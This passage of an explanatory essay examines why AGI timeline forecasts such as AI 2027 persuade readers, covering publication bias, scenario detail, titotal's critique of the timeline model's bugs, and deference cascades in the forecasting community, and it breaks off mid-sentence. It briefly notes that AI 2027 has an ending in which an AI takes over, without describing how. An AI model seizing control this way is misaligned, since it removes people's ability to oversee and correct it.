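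That judgement itself attracted attention. At one count the essay had 1,454 likes on Patel's site, compared with 351 for his interview with Ilya Sutskever and 339 for the one with Andrej Karpathy, both of whom helped found OpenAI. Readers may like written pieces more often than podcasts, which would exaggerate the essay's appeal in this comparison. His notes on a trip to China, for example, had 919 likes.

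Miessler's rebuttal, *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, mentions two other podcasts where Patel had discussed the subject as a guest, and quotes Patel's joke that he had "pretended to know things about AI" on one of them. Miessler's objection was about practical skill, which interviews don't supply. He argued that Patel had spent only about 100 hours experimenting with the models and was blaming them for his own inexperience.

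The table shows each author's training and the position they held when the text came out.

| Author | Training | Position at the time | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught; no high school or college | Researcher at an institute he helped found | Essays, 2006–2009 |
| Nick Bostrom | Doctorate in philosophy; also studied physics and computational neuroscience | Director of an Oxford institute | *Superintelligence*, 2014 |
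| Ajeya Cotra | Degree in electrical engineering and computer science | Analyst at Open Philanthropy | "Biological anchors" report, 2020 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Degree in social studies | Co-head of Open Philanthropy | Essays on AI timelines, 2021 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Philosophy; left a doctorate | Researcher at a small nonprofit | "What 2026 Looks Like", 2021 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics, mathematics and statistics | Recently dismissed from OpenAI | *Situational Awareness*, 2024 |
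| Dwarkesh Patel | Degree in computer science | Podcast host | Essay on AGI timelines, 2025 |

Most people in the table already had an income and colleagues who discussed AI when they wrote their texts, and several had an audience. These advantages probably helped them write the texts as well as get them noticed. None of them was a complete outsider who entered the field through a single text. Their training varies too much to explain their standing, and none had a long career building AI systems.

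### What a long text is evidence of

A written argument gives readers reasoning to correct, which a bare date such as 2032 does not. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) pointed out that AI companies were paying for training environments in which models practise particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel reasoned that this would be a waste of effort if the companies were close to AI that learns like a person, because such AI could pick up the skills on the job. A critic could reply that practice on many separate skills might be how a model acquires the general ability to learn, or that the companies might just want something to sell in the meantime.

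Writing about a possible future at length can also change how plausible the author finds it. Kokotajlo told Collier that when he works out the concrete details, the future sometimes looks less plausible than he expected because there are "plot holes" he can't fix. At other times each step makes sense and he takes the possibility more seriously. Writing can also raise new questions. He considered how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings only because his story had reached the point where millions of people were asking them.

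The same post shows how readers can miss the result of such a test. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story through AGI, but he told Patel that when he got to 2027, with AI beginning to automate its own development, he found it so confusing and uncertain that he deleted the last chapter and published the rest. His readers therefore saw the years he could write about with some confidence, and later praised him for them. *AI 2027* is his second attempt to write the part about AGI, this time with a team. When Collier asked how far the first forecast should lead her to trust the second, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either", and noted that the new scenario is harder to get right because it contains more technological transitions.

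Patel defends long writing as hard to fake. He has met people who post clever remarks on Twitter but show no deeper knowledge in person, while anonymous bloggers have usually known more than he expected. This is one man's experience, but it makes sense, because a person can borrow one good sentence more easily than forty connected pages. Any interactional expertise the author has will also show in the text.

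But long writing also requires abilities unrelated to forecasting. Alexander, talking about blogs in general, says his best early sign of a good blogger is that the person posts every day, as he did for at least a year. He guesses that good bloggers are rare because the work needs perhaps five skills, each of which about 20% of people have. If the skills were independent, only about one person in 3,000 would have all five. The skills he mentions include having ideas, writing well and producing a lot, but not being right about the future. He also thinks bloggers need courage.

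Popular writers on AI timelines have proved that they can write very well, but most have never had their forecasting tested. The two abilities probably overlap, since both need clear thinking, but someone in the top 0.03% of writers could easily be an average forecaster.

Publishing early also helps an author become an authority. Alexander remarks that people with questions about quantum computing ask Scott Aaronson, who has a blog, while hundreds of other professors in the field remain unknown. This does little harm, because all of these professors have shown that they know the subject. Nobody has identified a comparable group for AI timelines, so the first person to publish a thorough treatment may be the best available expert or may just have started first, and citations to their work don't show which.

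These objections apply to using a text as a credential, and matter much less to readers who check its argument. But few people have time to check a book-length argument, so most judge the author by how thorough the argument appears.

### Who chooses to publish

Even if every author is honest and careful, readers can get a false idea of how common a view is by counting the people who write about it. Imagine 1,000 people who follow AI, of whom 100 expect AGI soon and 900 do not. Suppose 20% of those who expect it soon publish something about it, because they find it urgent, but only 2% of the others do. That gives 20 authors who expect AGI soon and 18 who don't, so people who expect it soon make up 10% of the group but 53% of the authors. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real rates. The size of the distortion depends on the ratio between the two publishing rates.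 Here it is ten to one, which turns odds of 1 to 9 in the whole group into odds of 10 to 9 among the authors.

There are good reasons to expect published forecasts to lean toward earlier dates. AI Impacts' 2015 analysis, *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, points out that people worry more about events that are close, so those who expect AI within a decade talk about it more than those who expect it in a century. Someone writing a book about the year 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, but otherwise may not think to raise it. Collections of predictions can also omit the negative ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and one collection recorded Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's.

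*Timelines to Transformative AI* had the same problem. Its author explained in a comment on the paper that the search had begun with people well known in the field, which produced a sample that leaned heavily in one direction. The author suspected a skew towards early dates and sought out the economist Robin Hanson for balance.

The measured effect is smaller than in the example. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, which people answer whether or not they feel strongly, and found that the statements predicted dates less than a decade earlier. But most of the surveys were of AI researchers, and optimists may be more likely to become AI researchers. If so, comparing statements with surveys can't detect this bias, because both share it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that the bias could amount to decades, but concedes that expertise might explain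 the same gap.

Defenders of the writers can reply that people publish because they know more. Suppose that 76 of the same 1,000 people have studied the question closely, and that 40 of them expect AGI soon while 36 don't. If half of each group publishes, there will again be 20 authors who expect AGI soon and 18 who don't. Of the other 924 people, 60 expect it soon and 864 don't, and none of them publish. The authors are now among the people best placed to judge, and the 10% figure for the whole group mostly reflects the opinions of people who haven't looked into the question. Every count is the same as before, so counting authors can't show which explanation is true.

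In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015), Katja Grace compared public predictions made since 2000 by 13 researchers working specifically on AGI and 16 other AI researchers. The AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier. They might have known more, been too optimistic about their own projects, or entered the field because they already expected success. Grace tried to tell these explanations apart by considering what pattern of dates each would produce. She concluded that all of them roughly fitted the data, though she thought selection into the field almost certainly accounted for part of the gap.

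Both stories can be true if people take up the subject because they already expect AGI soon and then learn more about it than others do. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, takes this view of the heads of AI companies. It says that selection affects their views and that they have been too optimistic, but that they were also among the people who were most right about recent progress.

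Selection can also favour late dates. AI Impacts notes that people like to state beliefs they think others don't hold, which encourages both unusually early and unusually late forecasts. By 2025, company heads were predicting AGI so soon that a later date was the more surprising forecast among people who followed the industry. Patel wrote in June that AGI would take longer, and his essay drew more likes than his interviews with two of OpenAI's founders.

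## How detail, numbers and models make a forecast persuasive

*AI 2027* looks very thorough. It combines a month-by-month story, two endings, five research supplements, simulation code, and a title that names a year. All of these make the forecast easier to believe, but some add much less evidence than others about when advanced AI will arrive.

### What each part adds

Kokotajlo and colleagues found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, so they made theirs as concrete and quantitative as they could. Their story includes advertisements for an AI assistant that can order a burrito, and a model called Agent-1 that takes 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4. Details like these help readers picture how one event could lead to the next, but they don't show how sure the authors were.

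Writing AI 2027 as a story tested the team's ideas, as it had with Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out an imagined course of events. A story developed this way is somewhat more plausible than a first draft, but an equally careful team could also write a consistent story in which AI progress stalls.

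AI 2027 has two endings. The team first finished the one in which the AI takes over, then wrote a hopeful one from roughly the same premises. Superhuman AI arrives in 2027 in both, so the endings give readers something to argue about but add no evidence about timing. Readers busy comparing them may not think to ask what happens if such AI takes another fifteen years.

The supplements to AI 2027 cover computing power, timelines, the pace of progress once AI can do the coding, the AI's goals, and security. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the supplements turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to the debate. Readers could easily assume the team built its models first and then wrote up the results as a story.

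Kokotajlo has described a less orderly process, in which the team worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months. The team took the original date from his median, which rested on general arguments and a crude early version of one of the models. The computing forecast fed directly into the story, but the timeline model served mainly as a check on a date the team already had. Lifland estimated that the team put about 5% as much effort into the timeline model as into the scenario.

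A check of this kind is still evidence. Kokotajlo said the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible, and the modelling helped move his own median to 2028. But the check is weaker evidence than a date derived from the model, because the people who chose the inputs already knew roughly what answer they expected.

The simulation code lets anyone rerun the forecast with different assumptions. Each run draws a value for every uncertain quantity from a range that the forecasters chose, and many runs together produce a smooth curve of probabilities. The curve would be just as smooth if the ranges were badly wrong, which readers without technical training may not realise. *The Nonsense Math Effect* (Eriksson, 2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research abstracts, some of which included an irrelevant sentence containing an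 equation. People from the humanities and social sciences tended to rate the abstracts with the equation higher, while those from mathematics, science and technology did not.

### The year in the title

In the story, a company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement on dates (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), defines this as an AI that does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget.

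They forecast its arrival with two models, then made an overall forecast that allowed for other influences, such as politics and the economy. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch contributed their own estimates. The table gives each median, with the 80% interval in brackets.

| Forecast for a superhuman coder | Eli Lifland | Nikola Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
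| Benchmarks-and-gaps model, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall forecast, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
| Time-horizon model, revised May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | none | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model, revised May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | none | none |

None of the overall medians was 2027. The authors disclosed this in the first footnote on the front page, which described the scenario as roughly their mode and their medians as "somewhat longer" but didn't give the medians. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Kokotajlo explained that by the time his median moved, it was too late to shift the whole story back a year. In November 2025 the team added a more prominent notice "to prevent misunderstandings".

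A story needs specific dates, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice, but most people who hear of a forecast never read its footnotes. Someone who knew only the title *AI 2027* would think of a single year, while Lifland's median was three years later and his interval extended past 2050.

### Why detail and confidence persuade

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of whether extra detail can make a prediction seem more likely. In July 1982, the researchers questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47%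 for the invasion and suspension together.

These averages can't both be right, because any future that includes both events also includes the suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect when they asked 245 students about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. The students gave it a 2.2% chance on average, but 3.1% when the question added that an earthquake in California had caused it.

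Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination but mislead people estimating probabilities, partly because people can picture a plan succeeding step by step more easily than the many ways it could fail. AI might arrive late because of a chip shortage, new laws, nervous investors or an unforeseen technical problem, and no single story covers all of these. In their experiments, each participant saw only one version of a forecast, either bare or detailed. Readers of *AI 2027* likewise see the detailed scenario without a bare forecast to compare it with. However, the experiments used single sentences about improbable events, so they don't measure how much a book-length scenario changes anyone's estimate.

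Confidence also makes a forecast persuasive. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone had participants compare two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. The advisers were equally good at telling which stocks would rise, but one gave more extreme probabilities than his accuracy justified. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more.

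Seeing an adviser's record can reverse the advantage of sounding confident. In two studies reported in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun, 2013), participants who learned how accurate the advisers had been gave low credibility ratings to those who had been confident and wrong. When this information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser seemed confident, so inaccurate advisers could avoid being checked by sounding confident.

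Forecasts of AGI resemble the condition without feedback. *AI 2027* did give wide intervals, which Price and Stone's overconfident adviser didn't. But its title and dated story look much more confident, and many more people have seen them than have seen the intervals.

### How likely is a long story?

If a forecast depends on ten independent steps, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 35% (0.9^10). But a reader who finds each step convincing can easily find the whole forecast convincing too.

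Defenders of detailed forecasts reply that the steps are not independent. If AI turns out to be good at writing code, it will probably also be good at running experiments, and investors will probably spend more on it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI progress stays fast, in which case each step has a 97% chance, and a 20% chance that it slows down, in which case each step has a 62% chance. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises to about 59%. (If the steps always succeeded or failed together, it would be 90%.)

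Lifland and Jurkovic built this correlation into one of their models, which adds up the time needed to overcome several obstacles, such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback. They think the difficulties are probably related, so a simulation run that draws a long time for one obstacle tends to draw long times for the others.

Kokotajlo and colleagues described the story as "one of many possible futures" and never claimed that every detail would come true. They compared it to an American military exercise about Taiwan, which can be useful even if no war follows that course. The date doesn't depend on most of the plot. A superhuman coder could arrive in 2027 even if China doesn't steal an AI model first, as it does in the story. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives good reason to doubt the whole story, but only the steps that AI progress requires make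 the date less likely.

### The model behind the date

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who acknowledged that he was no expert on AI, published a long critique of the AI 2027 timeline model. He objected less to its dates than to its method, which he thought had little support from data or theory. Lifland checked a draft of the critique for factual errors. That December, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) replied in full in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

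titotal concentrated on the simpler of the two models, which starts from the work of METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The best public model in early 2025 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how fast this horizon was doubling and what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central guess for the horizon was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central guess was six weeks. The model needs such a number, but no existing data could supply it.

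#### A curve that reaches infinity

The two forecasters put the current doubling time at about 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay the same, which is exponential growth, and a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, which is one kind of "superexponential" growth. (He gave 10% to a slowdown.) In the superexponential case, the total time for any number of doublings, in months, is

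4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …)

This sum never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon after *t* months is 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.6), which becomes infinite at 45 months, around the start of 2029. When titotal entered a date in 2030, he got a complex number. The forecast didn't use the curve that far out, but he pointed out that the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on how capable AI is today.

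Lifland's threshold of 10 working years is about 16 doublings from a starting point of 15 minutes. Exponential growth would take 73 months to reach it, and the superexponential curve would take 37. If today's AI could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, one 60-billionth as long, exponential growth would take more than 19 years. The superexponential curve would take 45 months, only eight more than from 15 minutes.

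Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. They think each doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable, so a much weaker AI would also start with much slower doublings. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't show that doublings do get easier.

The case for faster-than-exponential growth in AI's time horizons relies mainly on two arguments. The first is that horizons measure AI against people, so AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such AI is possible with finite resources, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. The second is that very long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so AI that can handle a 1,000-year task has little left to learn before it can handle a 2,000-year one.

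titotal was not convinced. With the central settings, he calculated, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, and he asked what could cause so large an improvement in so short a time. He also showed that one of the original supporting arguments, about companies releasing their models sooner after training, pointed the other way, and the authors withdrew it. On the main question the two sides moved further apart. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think that they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. They agree that the recent data are only weak evidence for it, so their case depends mostly on the conceptual arguments.

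#### A bug in the speed-ups

The model also assumes that AI will increasingly speed up AI research. The multiplier for research speed starts at about 1.1, meaning AI already makes research 10% faster, and with Lifland's settings it reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found a multiplier below 1 for earlier years, which would mean that AI had once slowed research down. That contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by 3–30%.

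The cause was a coding error. Lifland had meant only the amount above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway to the superhuman coder, it therefore used 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, instead of 1.87. Correcting this alone moved the model's median about nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit past data better, although Lifland and Kokotajlo admit this was partly luck, because they hadn't tested the fit before publishing.

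#### A fit that the simulation didn't use

The forecasters preferred their other model, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has compared AI with human engineers. The supplement shows a curve fitted to past scores, which predicts that AI will match the best humans in 2026. titotal read the code and found that the simulation used date ranges the forecasters had entered themselves, not this curve. Jurkovic's range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031.

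He also objected to the curve. It levels off at a maximum score, which the authors assumed to be 2.0, well above the 1.5 they assigned to the best human. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, AI had almost reached it already in the resulting fit. He thought this absurd, and mentioned it to show that the data couldn't settle the question.

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended both choices, saying it was reasonable to estimate a maximum from what human experts had achieved and to adjust a fitted curve when they had reason to distrust it. They conceded that the write-up hadn't made the adjustment clear enough and that the RE-Bench step had little point. They said they had kept the step partly because of time pressure, and they left it out of their next model. titotal had also mistakenly written at first that the supplement left out the date ranges altogether, but he withdrew the claim when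 Lifland and Kokotajlo showed him the table.

#### A graph that didn't come from the model

The project's best-known graph shows time horizons curving steeply upwards towards a superhuman coder in 2027. titotal noticed that its caption described each doubling as 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The original version also placed the latest AI model at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest data points. Lifland confirmed that the curve hadn't come from the simulation and that he had meant it as a rough picture of the scenario's events.

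The graph mattered because Alexander and Kokotajlo had both shared it, with new test results, as modest support for their forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised and reported another bug, which had made the curve steeper in 2025 than they intended. They pointed out, though, that a typical path from the real model was lower than the published curve in 2025. The same test results would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates if the graph had shown that path. The error therefore didn't exaggerate that evidence, although it did make the model look more precise than it was.

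### After the corrections

titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, each received $500 under a scheme that the authors had set up to reward people who found mistakes. In the time-horizon model with Lifland's settings, the corrections and a few smaller improvements moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

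Both sides could find support in these numbers. A delay of more than two years is large for a forecast whose main attraction was its date, and it came from two people outside the project. But 30% is a substantial chance, and the forecast's main claim had been that 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland's overall median had been 2030 from the start, partly because he thought factors the model left out would more likely cause delay.

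titotal's most general criticism would apply even to a model without bugs. METR's series had only 11 data points, and the model had at least six adjustable numbers. He drew six curves that arguably fitted the data, given some plausible excuse for ignoring certain points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to ten years away, and one never got there. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog. They kept their model complicated because they would otherwise have had to allow for the same influences by intuition, where nobody could inspect them.

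Discussing the supplement, one LessWrong commenter argued that a straightforward extrapolation of a trend gives readers evidence from the trend, but when capable forecasters adjust a model until it feels right, its output is mainly evidence of what they believe. Lifland mostly agreed and accepted that the many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust the forecast, though he thought METR's data gave the model more empirical support than the commenter allowed. FutureSearch's forecasters similarly cautioned in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

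Lifland hesitated to tell readers this in the supplement itself because he was afraid that a prominent warning would lead people outside his community to dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. In December 2025 he and his co-authors added a disclaimer saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

The two sides still disagree about what people should do with such a model. titotal had seen people base life decisions on *AI 2027*, and he recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid an implicit forecast, since even someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about how long lawyers will be in demand. He argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* praises titotal's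 technical work but calls him too confident in his philosophical conclusions.

Other readers objected that a bad model can be worse than none. They cited a well-known economics paper on government debt, which politicians used to justify spending cuts before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. A bad model does the most harm when its readers trust it more than its makers do, so whether it is worse than none depends partly on how plainly the makers describe its weaknesses.

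### No independent referee

The economist Tyler Cowen called titotal's critique excellent and took it as a reason why the authors should have submitted their work to a journal. Mowshowitz also thanked titotal for a careful critique, but he disagreed with Cowen about journals. He thought the way to attract such critiques was to publish a long answer online, even a wrong one, and improve it in response.

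A reader replied that Mowshowitz had missed the purpose of peer review. A journal editor picks independent reviewers and decides whether the authors have dealt with the objections. In this exchange, the authors decided which criticisms to accept and how much to pay for them, while titotal called the models "bad" in his title. Nobody without a stake in the outcome ruled on the remaining disputes, such as the one over superexponential growth.

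Many people read the scenario before publication, but few examined its timeline model. Lifland said the team sent the supplement to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, and that almost none of them looked at it. The FutureSearch forecasters did look at it, but the team mainly wanted their estimates for the model's inputs and then made them co-authors. None of these people raised the problems that titotal found. A reader who saw a long list of reviewers could reasonably have assumed that someone had checked the math.

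Peer review might not have done much better, since reviewers often don't run an author's code, and it could have delayed publication by months in a fast-moving field. It also doesn't rule out public criticism afterwards. Its main advantage would have been getting corrections made before publication, when they would have reached far more readers, because most people who read *AI 2027* will never see the critique.

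### Concrete enough to be wrong

titotal could find these errors only because the authors had published their assumptions, numbers and code. Someone who writes that AI may transform society within a few decades gives critics nothing to recalculate, and risks no correction. The AI Futures Project also offered to bet against people who disagreed with its forecasts, and to pay $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. The same details that make *AI 2027* persuasive to a casual reader make it unusually easy for a determined one to attack.

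This defence works better for some details than for others. Readers can check a forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2025 and can rerun a simulation. The burrito and the dialogue between fictional officials make the story more vivid, but nobody would think the forecast was wrong if they turned out differently.

titotal entered the project's contest with a scenario of his own, called "Slopworld". Lifland and Kokotajlo commended him for it and encouraged people to read it, but noted that he had specifically said it was not a forecast. He had also declined to offer a timeline model to replace theirs, because he thought that turning his beliefs into yearly predictions would only make people overconfident.

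## How forecasts spread through a community by deference

titotal went through the *AI 2027* timeline model closely enough to find a bug in its code. Very few people with an opinion on AI timelines have done anything like that. Most take their date, or much of it, from someone they trust, without checking the argument themselves. This is deference, and it is often sensible. A person with one free evening will probably get closer to the truth by copying a careful analyst than by building a model of AI progress. The trouble comes when people who have all copied the same analyst count each other as separate evidence.

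*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, an October 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that forecasts were already spreading through the community by deference. Its author suspected that few people who gave a date had an independent impression, meaning a forecast based only on their own reasoning. Everyone might be learning from everyone else while all the knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Members would then hear the same views repeatedly and conclude that the community had more or less settled the question.

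In 2018, more than a dozen people told one commenter that AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter tried to trace the forecast to its source and spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so deferring to him had worked. But almost nobody in the chain could or would explain the reasoning, and the dozen opinions may all have come from one person.

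### Whom people deferred to in 2022

The post's author also helped run a survey, which Kokotajlo had suggested, to find out who the ten people were. That month, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named the sources they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, whose "biological anchors" report was then two years old. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, came next, well ahead of everyone else. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the overall pattern.

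Respondents named Metaculus and the surveys of AI researchers less often than the author had expected. He was pleased about both, and about the surveys partly because researchers' answers are so inconsistent. A reader replied that the research group Epoch had weighted the sources differently, giving more weight to Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, and less to Cotra.

The organisers then grouped sources whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report in an Open Philanthropy group, Yudkowsky with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Kokotajlo in a group of his own. Grouped this way, the five most popular people counted as three sources. Someone who named Cotra first and Karnofsky second was drawing on overlapping work, because Karnofsky's forecast relied on Cotra's report. The organisers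 called the grouping just one reasonable choice.

Even respondents who named themselves may have been less independent than they sound. Someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework gets a personal forecast, but Cotra decided which quantities to estimate. The organisers acknowledged that respondents probably drew the line between deferring and thinking for themselves in different places. Having one's own view also carries prestige in this community, and one reader suggested that the survey showed whom people *claim* to defer to.

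The survey was also open to anyone, so its 91 respondents may not represent the forums' users, let alone everybody who acts on AI timelines. The organisers asked respondents to rank their sources but not to weight them, so they couldn't distinguish someone who relied almost entirely on Cotra from someone who slightly preferred her. Some of the less popular sources may themselves have deferred to the popular ones, in which case the survey understated how concentrated opinion was.

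The survey was done the month before ChatGPT came out and long before *AI 2027*. Nobody seems to have repeated it. Kokotajlo would probably rank higher now, but the evidence is scattered remarks, such as Scott Alexander's comment that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates.

### A community seen from outside and from inside

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the wider community around these forums in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and the risk of human extinction have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine four activities that sustain it: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

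To show how these fit together, they imagine a computer science student whose reading, career plan and colleagues all come from one community. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. Because of those debates, the student chooses a career in AI and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading the community's research at night.

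Forecasting fits into such a cycle because an early date makes safety work look urgent. That attracts students and donors, some of whom go on to produce or pay for more forecasts. Ahmed and colleagues think that moral convictions and claims to knowledge have fused in this community, and that outsiders therefore need to understand its culture to judge its claims. They also stress the importance of its funding. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried backed a fund that made grants to many of the community's projects. The fund ended when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived.

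The study is descriptive, so it can't show that the forecasts are wrong; medical researchers also share values, funders and conferences. But the study does give a reason to expect members of the community to make similar mistakes. In one discussion, the community offered little substantive response, and a reader complained that the introduction was hard to follow and never got to its main point.

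Insiders have made harsher criticisms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field where researchers share offices, homes and partners, and where a small circle of donors funds much of the work. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million for work on transformative AI since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder. The article warns that people in such a close group may mistake groupthink for truth. It is more about safety research than timelines, but many of the same people work on both.

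Some researchers reasonably defend sharing work outside journals and conferences because it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers far too long in this field. People who know each other can also exchange ideas with one message, and LessWrong offers detailed, good-faith discussion that traditional journals rarely match.

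A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that a community can also form its forecasts by reacting against its opponents. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long doubted that current methods will lead to AGI. If members distrust him enough, hearing his doubts could make them expect AGI sooner. Their forecasts would then depend on Marcus as much as if they agreed with him, and they would have learned nothing from his arguments.

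### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, each person follows those before them, so later agreement adds no new evidence. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained in 1992 how a cascade can start even when everyone reasons perfectly.

In a simple version of their model, people take turns choosing between two answers, say "AGI soon" and "AGI late", which are equally likely to be right at the start. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time. They can see earlier people's choices but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who finds the two answers equally likely tosses a coin.

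1. Anna goes first. She has only her own evidence, which points to "soon", so she chooses "soon".
2. Ben can tell what Anna's evidence was. If his agrees with it, he also chooses "soon". If his points to "late", the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose that, one way or the other, he chooses "soon".
3. Carol's evidence points to "late", which cancels Anna's. But Ben's choice still counts for something, because he was more likely to choose "soon" if his evidence favoured it. Carol works out that "soon" has about a 53% chance of being right, and chooses it against her own evidence.
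4. Dan realises that Carol would have chosen "soon" whatever her evidence was, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and makes the same choice. So does everyone after him.

The first two people both choose correctly 48% of the time and both choose wrongly 28% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. A cascade therefore begins almost certainly within the first few pairs, and it is wrong with probability 28 ÷ (28 + 48), or about 37%. If *p* is the chance that one person's evidence is right, the general formula is

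(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) ÷ 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

When people in a cascade follow earlier choices, making the group larger doesn't make it more accurate. A thousand people choosing this way are right about 63% of the time, barely better than one person choosing alone. If just 101 of them wrote down their private evidence and took a majority vote, they would be right about 98% of the time. People have the same evidence in both cases, but in a cascade they stop acting on it, so others can't infer it from their choices.

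Cascades are also fragile, because even when a thousand people agree, their agreement rests on what the first two knew. One new public finding, no more reliable than a single person's evidence, can be enough to make people use their own evidence again. A sudden change of mind across a community may therefore mean that the old consensus was based on little evidence.

AI timelines fit the model only in part. Forecasters publish dates and probabilities rather than choosing between two answers, and they often include their reasons, from which a reader can recover much more of the evidence than Carol could. The model better describes people who exchange only dates in conversation, as those in the 2018 story did.

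### What ten opinions are worth

Forecasters can also make the same mistakes without copying anyone. They may use the same data, read the same posts or define AGI in the same way. Statisticians have a simple way to allow for this. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*. The average of their forecasts is then as accurate as the average of

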